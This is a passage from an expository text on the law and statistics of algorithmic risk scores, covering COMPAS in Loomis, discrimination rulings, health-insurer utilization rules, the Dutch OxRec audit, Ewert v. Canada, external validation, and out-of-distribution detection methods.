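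- **Group data.** The court accepted that a sentence determined by the score might not be individualized. But it thought a score used alongside other factors gave the judge more information with which to individualize the sentence. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with such scores in about 10% of cases, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion.
- **Sex.** The court held that taking gender into account made the scores more accurate, which benefits defendants too. It also found that Loomis hadn't proved the judge relied on his gender.

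Under the court's conditions, a judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS score has to warn the judge that such scores identify high-risk groups and can't pick out a high-risk individual. The report also had to warn that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on people in Wisconsin. The Supreme Court of Canada considered a similar gap two years later in *Ewert v. Canada*.

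These conditions are hard to reconcile with what happened to Loomis. The trial judge mentioned the risk assessment when explaining why he ruled out probation. He later said he would have imposed the same sentence without it, and the supreme court accepted this. He may have been right, but nobody can check, and a judge defending his own sentence isn't an ideal witness. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* quotes the law professor Christopher Slobogin, who pointed out that a high score will still make a minimum sentence much less likely, all else being equal.

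The state's chief justice, Patience Roggensack, agreed with the result but complained that the opinion sometimes used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. In her view, judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. But a judge swayed even slightly by a score has relied on it to some extent.

### Sex and other protected traits

The Wisconsin court's defence of using gender, that it makes predictions more accurate, fails in American employment law. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a pension fund into which the city's Department of Water and Power had required women to pay 14.84% more than comparable men. The Court accepted that the average woman's pension cost more because women live longer on average.

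In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Department had required women to pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. Although women do live longer on average, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Department had violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of sex, race, colour, religion or national origin. The Court wrote that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" for disqualifying someone whom the generalization doesn't fit. Many of the women would die sooner than the average man, and they would have taken home less pay without any extra benefit in retirement.

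The Department replied that equal contributions would make men subsidize women. The Court pointed out that insurance always involves such subsidies, as when healthy people subsidize the medical care of the less healthy and unmarried workers subsidize the pensions of married ones. It added that actuaries could undoubtedly find differences in lifespan between races too, and that Congress had outlawed classification by both race and sex.

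Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented. He argued that an employer can find out whether a particular woman is strong enough for heavy work, but nobody can find out how long she will live. He would have allowed the use of reliable statistics where an individual test is impossible.

He had a point, because the ruling didn't lead the Department to assess anyone individually. Suppose all its employees earned the same, and each woman contributed $114.84 for every $100 a man contributed. With 10,000 men and 2,000 women, the Department could raise the same total by charging everyone about $102.47. Each woman would then pay according to the average lifespan of all 12,000 employees, which is still a group average. *Manhart* makes more sense as a rule about which groups an employer may use.

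The rule also has limits. The Court said that an employer could set aside equal sums for each worker and let retirees use the money to buy the largest pension available on the open market. Burger thought this anomalous, because the insurers selling those pensions could still use separate tables for men and women. The Court also denied the women refunds. It feared for the finances of pension funds, whose managers might well have thought the practice lawful.

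Loomis couldn't use *Manhart*'s reasoning directly, because Title VII applies to employers. He did cite *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 case in which the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state defended the law with statistics about young men, which the Court dismissed as "loose-fitting generalities". But *Craig* rested on equal protection and Loomis had argued only due process, so the court in *Loomis* did not decide whether a sentencing score that uses sex would pass equal protection's stricter test.

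The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result for insurance in the *Test-Achats* case, though for a narrower reason. A 2004 directive prohibited insurers from charging men and women different prices, but let member states make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged a Belgian law that used this exception for life insurance. In 2011 the court declared the exception invalid from 21 December 2012 because it had no end date and so could indefinitely defeat the directive's aim of equal treatment. The court did not rule out all pricing based on accurate group averages, and the ruling didn't stop insurers from pricing by age.

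### A Finnish loan refusal

The case closest to Ben's is from Finland. In July 2015 a man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused him. When he asked why, the company first said it didn't have to tell him, then explained that it had used a score from an outside service.

AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes how that score worked. The man had no payment defaults in the company's records or in the credit register, so the service scored him on his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence. It gave fewer points to groups in which bad credit records were more common, so men got fewer than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The company never looked into his income, and it would have given him the credit if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish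 as his first language.

Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which found in 2018 (decision 216/2017) that Svea Ekonomi had discriminated against him. The tribunal ordered the company to stop and backed the order with a conditional fine of €100,000. Svea Ekonomi said it would appeal but never did.

The company had done two separate things wrong. It had used protected traits, and it had refused him without assessing his own ability to pay. On the first point, the Ombudsman's request named gender, age, language and their combined effect, according to Equinet, the network of European equality bodies.

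A lender can discriminate even when it assesses each applicant individually, and it can fail to assess applicants individually without discriminating. For example, a company that checks every applicant's income and debts but then deducts ten points from men's scores discriminates by sex. Another company might ignore sex, age, language and residence, and score people by their phone model and the hour at which they shop. Unless those details stand in for a protected trait, it may not be discriminating against anyone, but it knows as little about its applicants' finances as Svea Ekonomi did.

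It isn't clear that the Finnish decision would stop the rival. AlgorithmWatch reads it broadly to mean that a lender can't decide solely on a score that contains nothing about the applicant's own credit history. But the tribunal was deciding a discrimination case. The stated purpose of Finland's *Non-discrimination Act* (Ministry of Justice, 2014) is to promote equality and prevent discrimination, and a separate statute covers sex discrimination. The missing assessment may have mattered only because, without it, the company couldn't justify treating the man worse. If so, the decision probably wouldn't stop the rival, though other laws might, such as the rule on automated decisions in Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation.

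The tribunal also went too far in saying that nobody's ability to repay can be deduced from where they live, even with statistical methods. If bad credit records are more common in some areas, a person's address does carry some information. A better criticism is that Svea Ekonomi could easily have got much better information by asking the man what he earned. The Los Angeles pension fund, by contrast, had no way of knowing when anyone would die.

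### What health insurers must look at

American health insurers face rules that directly address decisions made without assessing the individual. The rules cover *utilization review*, in which an insurer decides whether a treatment is medically necessary and therefore whether to pay for it. McDermott Will & Emery's *CMS Releases Guidance on Coverage Criteria, Use of AI and More* notes that several insurers face class actions over their alleged use of algorithms to deny claims.

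Since January 2024, the federal rule has required Medicare Advantage plans to decide medical necessity from the specific patient's circumstances. These plans are the private version of Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo of 6 February from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, says a plan may use an algorithm to help with a decision. The plan breaks the rule if the algorithm decides what to cover from "a larger data set instead of the individual patient's medical history", the doctor's recommendations or the clinical notes.

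The memo also says that plans can't use AI to shift their coverage criteria over time, because those criteria must be public and fixed. Without this restriction, a model that kept learning from new claims could gradually become stricter without anybody announcing a change.

California's legislature followed with *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), which the governor approved on 28 September 2024. It has been in force since 1 January 2025, according to Proskauer's *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*. An insurer must ensure that its software bases each determination on the patient's clinical history, the circumstances the doctor describes and other relevant information in the record, as applicable, and "does not base its determination solely on a group dataset". The statute defines artificial intelligence but does not define "group dataset".

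Under a separate clause, the software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may decide what is medically necessary, after considering the patient's history and circumstances.

The legislative record suggests that much of the concern was about bias. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024) warned that training data are often "contaminated with bias", which AI can disguise as mathematical neutrality. But the clause reaches beyond bias, because an insurer that removed all bias from its data would still have only a group dataset.

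The Tennessee General Assembly's *SB1261* (2025), a draft bill, introduces its requirements for insurers in almost the same words as California's. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 1856* (2026), also a bill, would go further by prohibiting insurers from using AI in utilization review.

State laws like these don't cover everyone. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, so a Californian in one of them must rely mainly on the Medicare rule. Federal law also exempts many employers from state insurance law if they pay their workers' medical bills themselves. For plans under Medi-Cal, California's programme for people on low incomes, the new requirements apply only if the state gets any federal approvals it needs and doesn't put federal funding at risk.

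### Three ways to read the group-data rules

Every trained model learns from group data, so a rule against relying on such data needs interpreting. It could ban trained models altogether, require the insurer to include the patient's own record in the model's input, or require the insurer to let that record override the model's prediction.

Walter, an invented patient, is 78 and goes into a nursing facility after surgery for a broken hip. His insurer's model uses his age, diagnosis and mobility on admission to predict a stay of 14 days. That is the median for 400 earlier patients with the same features, so about half of them stayed longer. On day nine Walter's wound becomes infected. On day 13 his therapist notes that he still needs two people to help him from bed to chair. The next day the insurer has to decide whether to keep paying.

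Under a ban, the insurer couldn't use the model at all, even to arrange home care for the week when Walter will probably need it. The reasoning behind a ban could also extend to ordinary medicine, since doctors learn from other patients how long hips take to heal, and treatment guidelines rest on trials of large groups. Neither the Medicare memo nor California's law supports being read as a ban. The memo expressly lets plans use software to predict a length of stay, and California requires insurers to review the performance of their tools periodically, which would be pointless if the tools were illegal. Minnesota's bill, by contrast, contains an explicit ban.

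A duty to use the record as input is much easier to satisfy. The model used Walter's age, diagnosis and mobility, so the insurer could say that it had complied on the day he arrived. If the insurer reran the model with his infection included, the prediction might rise to 19 days, but it would still be based on other patients, and the model might have no field for the therapist's note. The duty would rule out a model that used only a patient's postcode, and the score Svea Ekonomi used would probably fail a similar test for lenders. But the duty doesn't specify how much of the record the model must use or how much weight to give it. Joan's lender would easily pass the test for lenders because it used her own debts and credit score.

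Under the third reading, the insurer has to ask whether Walter still needs nursing care on day 14, and if he does, it must keep paying despite the prediction. The Medicare memo requires this. A predicted length of stay "alone cannot be used as the basis to terminate" the care. The plan must reassess the patient before it sends the notice, and it may stop paying only if he no longer meets the requirements for that level of care. If he appeals, the plan has to prove that stopping was correct. The rule can also work against a patient. If Walter had been walking well on day 10, the prediction wouldn't have entitled him to four more days.

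This is the most useful of the three readings for Walter, and it also guards against a flaw in the data. If insurers stopped paying for many of those 400 earlier patients on day 14, the median partly reflects when coverage ended. A model trained on such stays would reproduce the insurers' past payment decisions as predictions about healing. Banning the model would avoid that problem but also prevent its harmless uses. Adding more of Walter's record to the model wouldn't remove the problem.

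California's law is harder to classify. Its clause on group datasets, read alone, seems to impose only the input duty, because a model that uses any of the patient's record isn't relying "solely" on a group. The clause reserving decisions for clinicians comes closer to the third reading, but it requires the clinician to review and consider the record, and a clinician could do that and still accept the 14 days.

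Letting the record override the prediction works well for Walter because the insurer's legal question is about his current condition, which a nurse can check. A lender has to predict what will happen over the next three years. Paul could still benefit from such a duty, since a signed settlement is a good reason to discard a prediction based on his old debts. Joan has no comparable fact, so the duty would do little for her.

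### Predicting crime from a profile

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for crime, which also depends on the word "solely". Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has prohibited the use of AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on an assessment of their personality traits and characteristics. The ban also covers selling such a system or putting it into service for that purpose. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their behaviour. The Act's preamble lists nationality, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics.

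The article makes an exception for systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". So the police couldn't use AI to rank Ben's neighbours as likely burglars based on their addresses and debts. But if they found a neighbour's fingerprints on a broken window, they could use a system to help assess whether he was involved. This requirement resembles Thomson's demand for evidence causally connected to the event. The article covers risk assessments of people, so it generally doesn't apply to forecasts of which streets burglars will target next.

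Scores like Loomis's are harder to classify. COMPAS draws heavily on a person's criminal history, but a prediction based on someone's own past can still be profiling. If the "risk assessment" is the score itself, a European court that used COMPAS might be breaking the law, unless the exception applied. If it is the judge's overall view of the defendant, the score is only one input and the ban wouldn't apply. The second interpretation would permit roughly what Wisconsin permits, and it would be just as hard to know whether the judge would have reached the same view without the score.

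## Establishing the population for which a system is valid

Even where the law allows a court to use a risk score, the court needs to know whether the score is accurate for the people it judges. In the Loomis case, nobody had checked this for Wisconsin. *External validation* fills that gap by testing a system on people from a different place or period than those its developers used. An institution that wants to rely on a system should take five steps:

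1. State which people the system is for, in what setting and period, and which outcome it predicts. Joan's lender might write "salaried applicants for home loans in this region, 2026 to 2028, falling 60 days behind within three years". Joan, who is self-employed, is then outside the population by definition.
2. Test the system on records from that setting, by working out the scores people would have received and comparing them with what happened. A three-year outcome needs records at least three years old, so even a new test describes a slightly earlier population.
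3. Check both the ranking and the probabilities, for everyone together and then for each subgroup.
4. Verify the software that staff will use, by entering cases for which someone has worked out the right answer separately.
5. Set a date for retesting, and bring it forward if something important changes, such as the application form or the economy.

### Why a good ranking can come with wrong probabilities

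Validation studies often emphasize the AUC, which measures how well a system ranks people. Statisticians call this ability *discrimination*, a term unrelated here to unfair treatment. A system can keep a good AUC in a new population and still get everyone's probability wrong.

Suppose Joan's lender opens a branch in a richer region, where borrowers with the same debts and credit scores have half the odds of default. Someone with Joan's figures has a 12% risk of default in the old region but only about 6% in the new one, and a 20% risk falls to about 11%. Applicants keep the same order in the ranking, so the AUC hardly changes if they are otherwise similar. But if the lender kept its formula and its 10% limit, it would refuse people in the new region whose real risk was about 6%.

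The lender could repair this by subtracting 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, from everyone's log-odds. This kind of repair, *recalibration*, takes little data because the lender has to estimate only one number instead of a new weight for every feature. But it assumes each feature matters as much in the new region as in the old one. If heavy debts mattered less there and low credit scores mattered more, the recalibrated formula could match the overall default rate and still overstate the risk of people with heavy debts.

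### Why small groups stay unvalidated

Institutions that test each subgroup separately soon have too few people in a subgroup to estimate its risk precisely. Suppose a hospital tests a readmission score on its 40 dialysis patients, 10 of whom were readmitted within a month. The observed rate is 25%, and the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of underlying rates compatible with the data, runs from about 14% to 40%. If the hospital sends a nurse to everyone whose risk is above 30%, it can't tell from this test whether the typical dialysis patient should get a visit.

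The hospital would need around 800 patients to narrow the interval to about three points either side. At 40 a year that would take 20 years, and by then dialysis would have changed. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 people with the outcome in a validation sample, which would still take this hospital ten years. It could pool its records with other hospitals', but then it would have to show that their patients and care were similar to its own.

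Tests on such a small group often find no significant error, which may only mean that the group was too small for the test to detect one. This result is easy to misread as evidence that the score works. The hospital should say that the score is unvalidated for dialysis patients, and treat them accordingly.

### OxRec's move from Sweden to the Netherlands

The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors and courts about suspects and offenders. In 2018 it began using OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool, to help estimate whether they would reoffend within two years. By 2023 staff were running it about 43,500 times a year. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a February 2026 report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), concluded that the service had never applied the tool correctly.

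Researchers at Oxford had fitted OxRec to the records of 37,100 people in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch service wanted to use it on prisoners, but also on people with other sentences and on unconvicted suspects. It rightly asked the developers to test the tool first, using data on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden, and the predicted risks were much too high. About 44% of the released Dutch prisoners had reoffended within two years, compared with 59% of the Swedish ones.

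The developers recalibrated the tool by lowering the baseline risk and rescaling all the weights together, so each feature kept the relative importance it had in Sweden. This corrected the average prediction, but the Inspectorate found reasons to doubt that the Swedish weights suited Dutch cases. Eleven of the 13 features were now defined differently. In Sweden, for instance, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas Dutch staff also counted volunteering and looking after one's children.

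The service had also dropped two of the original features, migration background because using it would have been direct ethnic discrimination, and severe mental illness because it had no data. It kept the formula without refitting it and gave everyone the same values for the missing features. Each person received 30.75% of the weight for being an immigrant, which was the share of immigrants among the Swedish prisoners, and was scored as having no severe mental illness. Filling in an average is a reasonable way to estimate a whole population's risk, but it doesn't describe any individual, who either is an immigrant or is not. A person with psychosis got a lower score than the original formula would have given, and staff had no way to enter the diagnosis.

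### The swapped formulas

OxRec has one formula for prisoners and another for everyone else. When the Inspectorate read the service's program code, it found that someone had swapped them, so the software overstated the risk of people who hadn't been in prison and understated the risk of those who had. The code also used a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 for drug problems when predicting reoffending of any kind.

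A third fault was that the software treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as non-prisoners. Because of the swap, they got the prisoners' formula anyway, so the two mistakes cancelled out. Correcting only the swap would have given these people the wrong formula. This is a good reason to verify the whole program against known answers after each repair, as the Inspectorate recommends.

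To measure the damage, the Inspectorate ran all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers through both the service's version and the version the developers intended. It compared the resulting risk categories:

| Predicted outcome | Same category | Service's category too low | Service's category too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reoffending | 78.8% | 14.4% | 6.7% |
| Violent reoffending | 94.2% | 4.2% | 1.7% |

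The Inspectorate therefore estimated that the tool would have put about 21% of cases in a different category for general reoffending if the service had used it as intended. The share of real people affected could be higher or lower, because the simulation gave every combination of answers equal weight, although some are common among real offenders and others hardly ever occur. The intended version also includes migration background and severe mental illness, so part of the 21% comes from leaving those factors out rather than from programming errors. The service could hardly have put migration background back. A score described as "too low" is lower than the tool's design called for, but not necessarily lower than the person's real risk.

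Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, disputed the findings in an email reported in NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026). Fazel blamed the faults on the local software, which the original developers had no part in, and denied that the tool relied on old Swedish data, saying the team had adapted it for Dutch use. Fazel also said the Inspectorate had overstated the effect. In the developers' own simulation of 100,000 people, the average difference in predicted risk was about 1%. No more than 3% of people in comparable samples have severe mental illness.

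Fazel is right about who caused the programming errors. Both sides are partly right about the Swedish data, since the developers adjusted the general level of risk to Dutch records but kept the relative weights. The two simulations may also disagree less than they seem to. For general reoffending, the Inspectorate found that the software understated the risk in 75% of combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and overstated it in the rest by an average of 6.2. If errors in opposite directions cancel, the average is an understatement of only about two points. But a court can learn little from that average about one defendant, whose score could be wrong by more than 15 points. Similarly, the 3% figure means that the missing diagnosis affects few people, but their scores are no more accurate because the group is small.

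The tool also uses income and a score for the person's neighbourhood. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards both as likely proxies for race or nationality. An organization may use such proxies only under strict conditions, one of which is that they substantially improve the predictions. The probation service had defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it changed the predicted risk by only 0 to 2% on average. The Inspectorate pointed out that such a small effect makes it harder to argue that the tool needs the score.

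### Three tools for sex offences

The probation service also uses three points-based tools from North America for men suspected or convicted of sex offences. The Inspectorate found no errors in the formulas, but little evidence that they work in the Netherlands. Two of the tools, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, cover things that can change, such as hostility and loneliness, and the Inspectorate found no Dutch validation of either.

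Researchers had tested the third, STATIC-99R, on Dutch men who were in prison or in treatment between 1995 and 2002. It ranked them reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.74, but the study didn't examine calibration. So there is some evidence that a man with six points is more dangerous than a man with two, but no Dutch evidence that a score of six should be labelled "high risk".

The labels are confusing because "high" starts at a 19.6% chance of reoffending on STATIC-99R, but at 50% for general reoffending and 30% for violence on OxRec. Staff who use both see a percentage from OxRec but only a label and points from STATIC-99R, so they could easily assume that "high" means the same on both.

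### How far staff relied on the scores

The probation service argued in its defence that a person always makes the final judgement. In its December 2025 entry in the public Algorithm Register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, the service promised that there was "always meaningful human intervention" and that staff compared the score with their own assessment.

The Inspectorate found several things that could weaken that comparison. An internal training podcast told staff that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. For cases where OxRec rated someone low-risk and the officer thought medium, it suggested checking whether the percentage was within a point or two of the medium category and adjusting the professional judgement accordingly. The software showed staff the score immediately before their final assessment, which may have anchored them to it. It then copied the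 result into the report automatically, and anyone who disagreed had to give reasons.

The software didn't show which features had raised or lowered a score, and staff received too little explanation of the tool to recognize the people for whom it was less reliable. Of the five staff the Inspectorate interviewed, some said OxRec counted as much as their own estimate and could settle doubtful cases. Others said they still had to justify their assessment in full and could depart from the score.

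Staff reached the same result as OxRec in 78% of cases and as the sex-offence tools in 82%. These figures can't show how much staff relied on the tools, because two competent assessors working separately would also often agree. An earlier study by the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal record had the most influence on the final judgement, but that the score wasn't decisive.

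Staff did not notice the swapped formulas in about seven years of use. That isn't surprising, since nobody can tell by talking to a man whether his risk is 39% or 34%. Staff can catch a relevant fact that the form doesn't ask about, such as psychosis, but finding a programming error of this kind takes a software test.

### The pause, and what nobody can reconstruct

The Inspectorate told the service about its first findings in July 2025. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government's response to parliament, the service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn. It stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026. Staff continued to assess the risk of reoffending, using checks by colleagues instead of the score. The service kept using the three sex-offence tools but promised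 to include them in its improvements.

The service intends to bring OxRec back once it has verified the software and made the other improvements, and the ministry expected to report on progress in autumn 2026. The service had also begun repeating the Dutch validation by December 2025. The validation matters more than the corrected code, because software without errors would still apply weights derived from Swedish prisoners to Dutch suspects.

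In Struijs and Van Bruggen's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026), an exchange of parliamentary questions and answers, the MP Struijs asked why nobody had stopped the tool sooner and how many violent offenders had been released early because of it. State secretary Van Bruggen replied that staff needed new working arrangements before the service could pause the tool responsibly. Officials couldn't establish whether the faults had changed any advice or any court's decision, because each piece of advice rested on a human judgement that nobody could recreate.

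That is probably true of the advice, but not of the scores. The Inspectorate noted that the service could have refitted OxRec with the data it had collected since 2018. If those records include the answers staff entered, the service could run them through the corrected software and count how many real people would have been in a different category. The count wouldn't show who received the wrong sentence, but it would replace an estimate based on imaginary combinations and could identify people whose cases deserve review.

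### Ewert v. Canada

Dutch officials had a validation study to debate, but the prison service in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a Supreme Court of Canada case, had none for the prisoners in question. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, challenged five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. One was the Static-99, the predecessor of the STATIC-99R. The tools' developers had worked mostly with non-Indigenous people, and Ewert argued that nobody had shown the tools to be valid for Indigenous prisoners.

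A Canadian statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that any information it uses about an offender is as accurate, up to date and complete as possible. The majority held that this duty covers risk scores, so error-free records aren't enough if the service applies a dubious tool to them. Two dissenting judges thought the duty covered only the records. The service had known since 2000 of concerns that the tools might be less accurate for Indigenous people, but had kept using them without researching whether they were. The majority ruled that this broke the statute.

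The court declared that the service had breached its duty, but didn't order it to stop using the tools. The court said that to keep using them, the service would at least have to research whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and might have to stop using them on those prisoners, depending on the results.

The court didn't decide that the tools were biased. It also rejected Ewert's constitutional claims about liberty and equality, because he hadn't proved that the tools overstated the risk of Indigenous prisoners or led to harsher treatment. The service was at fault under the statute for lacking research on the tools, but Ewert needed that same research to prove his constitutional claims. A prisoner can't easily run a validation study, so a duty on the institution to investigate helps him more than a right to complain about proven errors.

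In 2022, after the judgment, Canada's Auditor General found that the prison service's method of assigning security levels still put disproportionately high numbers of Indigenous and Black prisoners in maximum security. That method combines a different scale with frequent overrides by staff, so the finding doesn't show whether the five tools Ewert challenged are accurate. But it suggests that a declaration about some tools won't by itself make an institution examine the rest.

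### The AI Act's rule on data

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this a general duty. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. To the extent the system's purpose requires, the data must also reflect the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use it. Swedish prison records from 2001 to 2009 would be hard to defend as data for assessing Dutch suspects today. But the article doesn't say how many people a subgroup needs to be "sufficiently" represented, so it doesn't help the hospital with 40 dialysis patients.

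The Act originally applied these requirements to most new high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The Inspectorate gave a date of 2 August 2030 for OxRec, which the probation service was already using. It considered OxRec high-risk rather than prohibited because a staff member's final assessment doesn't rest solely on profiling. That argument depends on staff exercising judgement, and the Inspectorate's own findings about the podcast and the software cast some doubt on whether they do.

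The probation service denied that OxRec was an AI system, because it doesn't keep learning after its release. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in the Dutch law journal article *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, reject that argument because the Act doesn't require a system to keep learning. They find the Inspectorate's view convincing at first sight, because an algorithm derived OxRec's weights from data. But they see room for doubt, because in a classical statistical model like this one, people choose the features and how they combine, and the algorithm only sets the weights. However, some simple spam filters work the same way, and computer scientists routinely call those machine learning.

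The Inspectorate decided that the three sex-offence tools aren't AI systems, because people devised their scoring rules. If the Inspectorate is right, Article 10 will, oddly, apply to OxRec, which its developers tested on 15,401 Dutch people, but not to STABLE-2007 or ACUTE-2007, for which the Inspectorate found no Dutch test.

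## Detecting a person outside the validated population

Joan's lender can learn from a validation study which people its formula works for, but a person or program still has to notice that Joan isn't one of them before the refusal goes out. Computer scientists call a case like Joan's *out-of-distribution*, meaning that its recorded features differ so much from the training data that the measured accuracy may not apply to it. Methods for finding such cases range from rules a clerk could apply to models more complicated than the one they check.

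### Rules, ranges and blanks

The simplest check is an eligibility rule. If the lender limits its formula to salaried applicants, its software can send Joan's application to a loan officer. But such rules cover only the exclusions someone thought of. A car salesman who lives on commission may tick "salaried", although his income is as uneven as Joan's.

A range check takes less foresight. For each field, the lender finds the range that contained 99% of earlier borrowers and flags any value outside it. This catches typing errors, such as a debt-to-income ratio of 450 instead of 45. A missing-data check flags applications with blanks in fields that earlier borrowers nearly always filled in. It has to run before the software replaces the blanks with averages, because afterwards the application looks complete and ordinary.

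False alarms add up when a system runs range checks on many fields. If checks on 20 unrelated fields each flag 1% of ordinary applicants, about 18% of those applicants will fail at least one. Each range check also covers only one field, so it can't detect two answers that are ordinary separately but very odd together.

### Distance from earlier cases

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far someone is from the average, allowing for the way features usually go together. Suppose that income and monthly card spending have a correlation of 0.8 among earlier borrowers, and that the lender standardizes both, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For someone with values *a* and *b*, and a correlation of ρ, the squared distance is:

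d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

(For any number of features, the formula is d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), where x holds the person's values, μ the averages, and Σ the covariances, which record how the features vary together.)

An applicant with high income and high spending, at (2, 2), has a squared distance of (4 − 6.4 + 4) ÷ 0.36, or 4.4. Another with high income and low spending, at (2, −2), has a squared distance of (4 + 6.4 + 4) ÷ 0.36, or 40. If the features follow bell curves, 99% of earlier borrowers have a squared distance below 9.2. With that cutoff, the lender flags only the second applicant. A range check would have treated the two applicants alike because they are equally far from average on each feature.

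The distance measure flags a man who earns a lot and spends little, a combination that rarely worries lenders. It shows only how unusual a person is, and many unusual people are good credit risks.

The result also depends on which columns the lender uses. Joan has the same debt ratio and credit score as Paul, so a distance based only on the formula's two inputs is the same for both. If the lender adds a column that is 1 for anyone who isn't salaried and 0 for everyone else, Joan's squared distance rises above 600, compared with a cutoff of 11.3 for three columns, because only 60 of the 40,000 earlier borrowers have a 1. A detector should therefore usually use more of the file than the model does.

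The Mahalanobis distance assumes that earlier borrowers form a single cluster. If they were instead a mix of young people with small loans and older people with large ones, an applicant halfway between the two groups may resemble none of them and still be close to the overall average. A *nearest-neighbour* check avoids this problem. The lender standardizes the features, measures the distance from the applicant to every earlier borrower, and uses the distance to the *k*th closest as the score.

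Joan's score depends on *k*, the number of neighbours, which someone has to choose. If *k* is 10, her nearest neighbours may all come from the 60 borrowers who weren't salaried, and she could look familiar even though ten people are far too few to show that the formula works for her. If *k* is 100, at least 40 of her neighbours must be salaried, and her score goes up. Irrelevant columns can also outweigh the relevant ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that keeping only the most useful features raised the AUC of Mahalanobis detectors on images by more than ten points on average. But the best features for spotting one kind of outsider were poor at spotting others, so choosing them requires knowing in advance who the outsiders will be.

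### Density models and disagreeing models

Density models estimate how common each combination of features is and flag the rare ones. A *normalizing flow* learns a reversible transformation that turns the training data into a normal distribution, where densities are easy to calculate. An *autoencoder* measures rarity indirectly, by compressing each record into a few numbers and reconstructing the record from them. After training on ordinary borrowers, it reconstructs similar records well and unusual ones badly, so the size of the error serves as a score of how unusual a record is.

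People with rare features can still belong to the validated population. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, warn that a density model can wrongly flag members of a small group that belongs in the population. Li and colleagues criticize density models more generally. Whether someone with features *x* is probably an outsider depends on the ratio p(x | outsider) ÷ p(x | insider), and a density model estimates only the denominator.

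Suppose insiders' values on one feature follow a bell curve centred on 0 and outsiders' values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model of the insiders flags someone at −3 as readily as someone at 3, though hardly any outsiders are at −3. Its AUC, here the chance that a random outsider gets a higher score than a random insider, is about 0.86. Flagging only high values would give 0.92, but a lender can't know to do that until it has data on some outsiders.

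Another approach is to train several models on different samples of the data, or from different random starting points, and see whether they agree about a person. The simplest measure is the standard deviation of their predictions. A more refined one uses *entropy*, which is 1 bit for a 50% chance and falls to 0 as the chance approaches 0% or 100%:

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

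If one model predicts a 10% risk for a borrower and another predicts 90%, the average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the disagreement between the models is the difference, 0.53 bits. If both models predict 50%, the outcome is just as uncertain, but the disagreement is zero.

Agreement among models is weak evidence that a person belongs to the validated population when all the models lack the same data. If the lender refitted its formula on ten different samples of salaried borrowers, the weights would barely change, and all ten versions would put Joan at around 12%. More data of the same kind makes this worse because, as Li and colleagues point out, the models converge as the training data grow and then give similar predictions for outsiders too.

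### Why a model can be confident about people unlike its data

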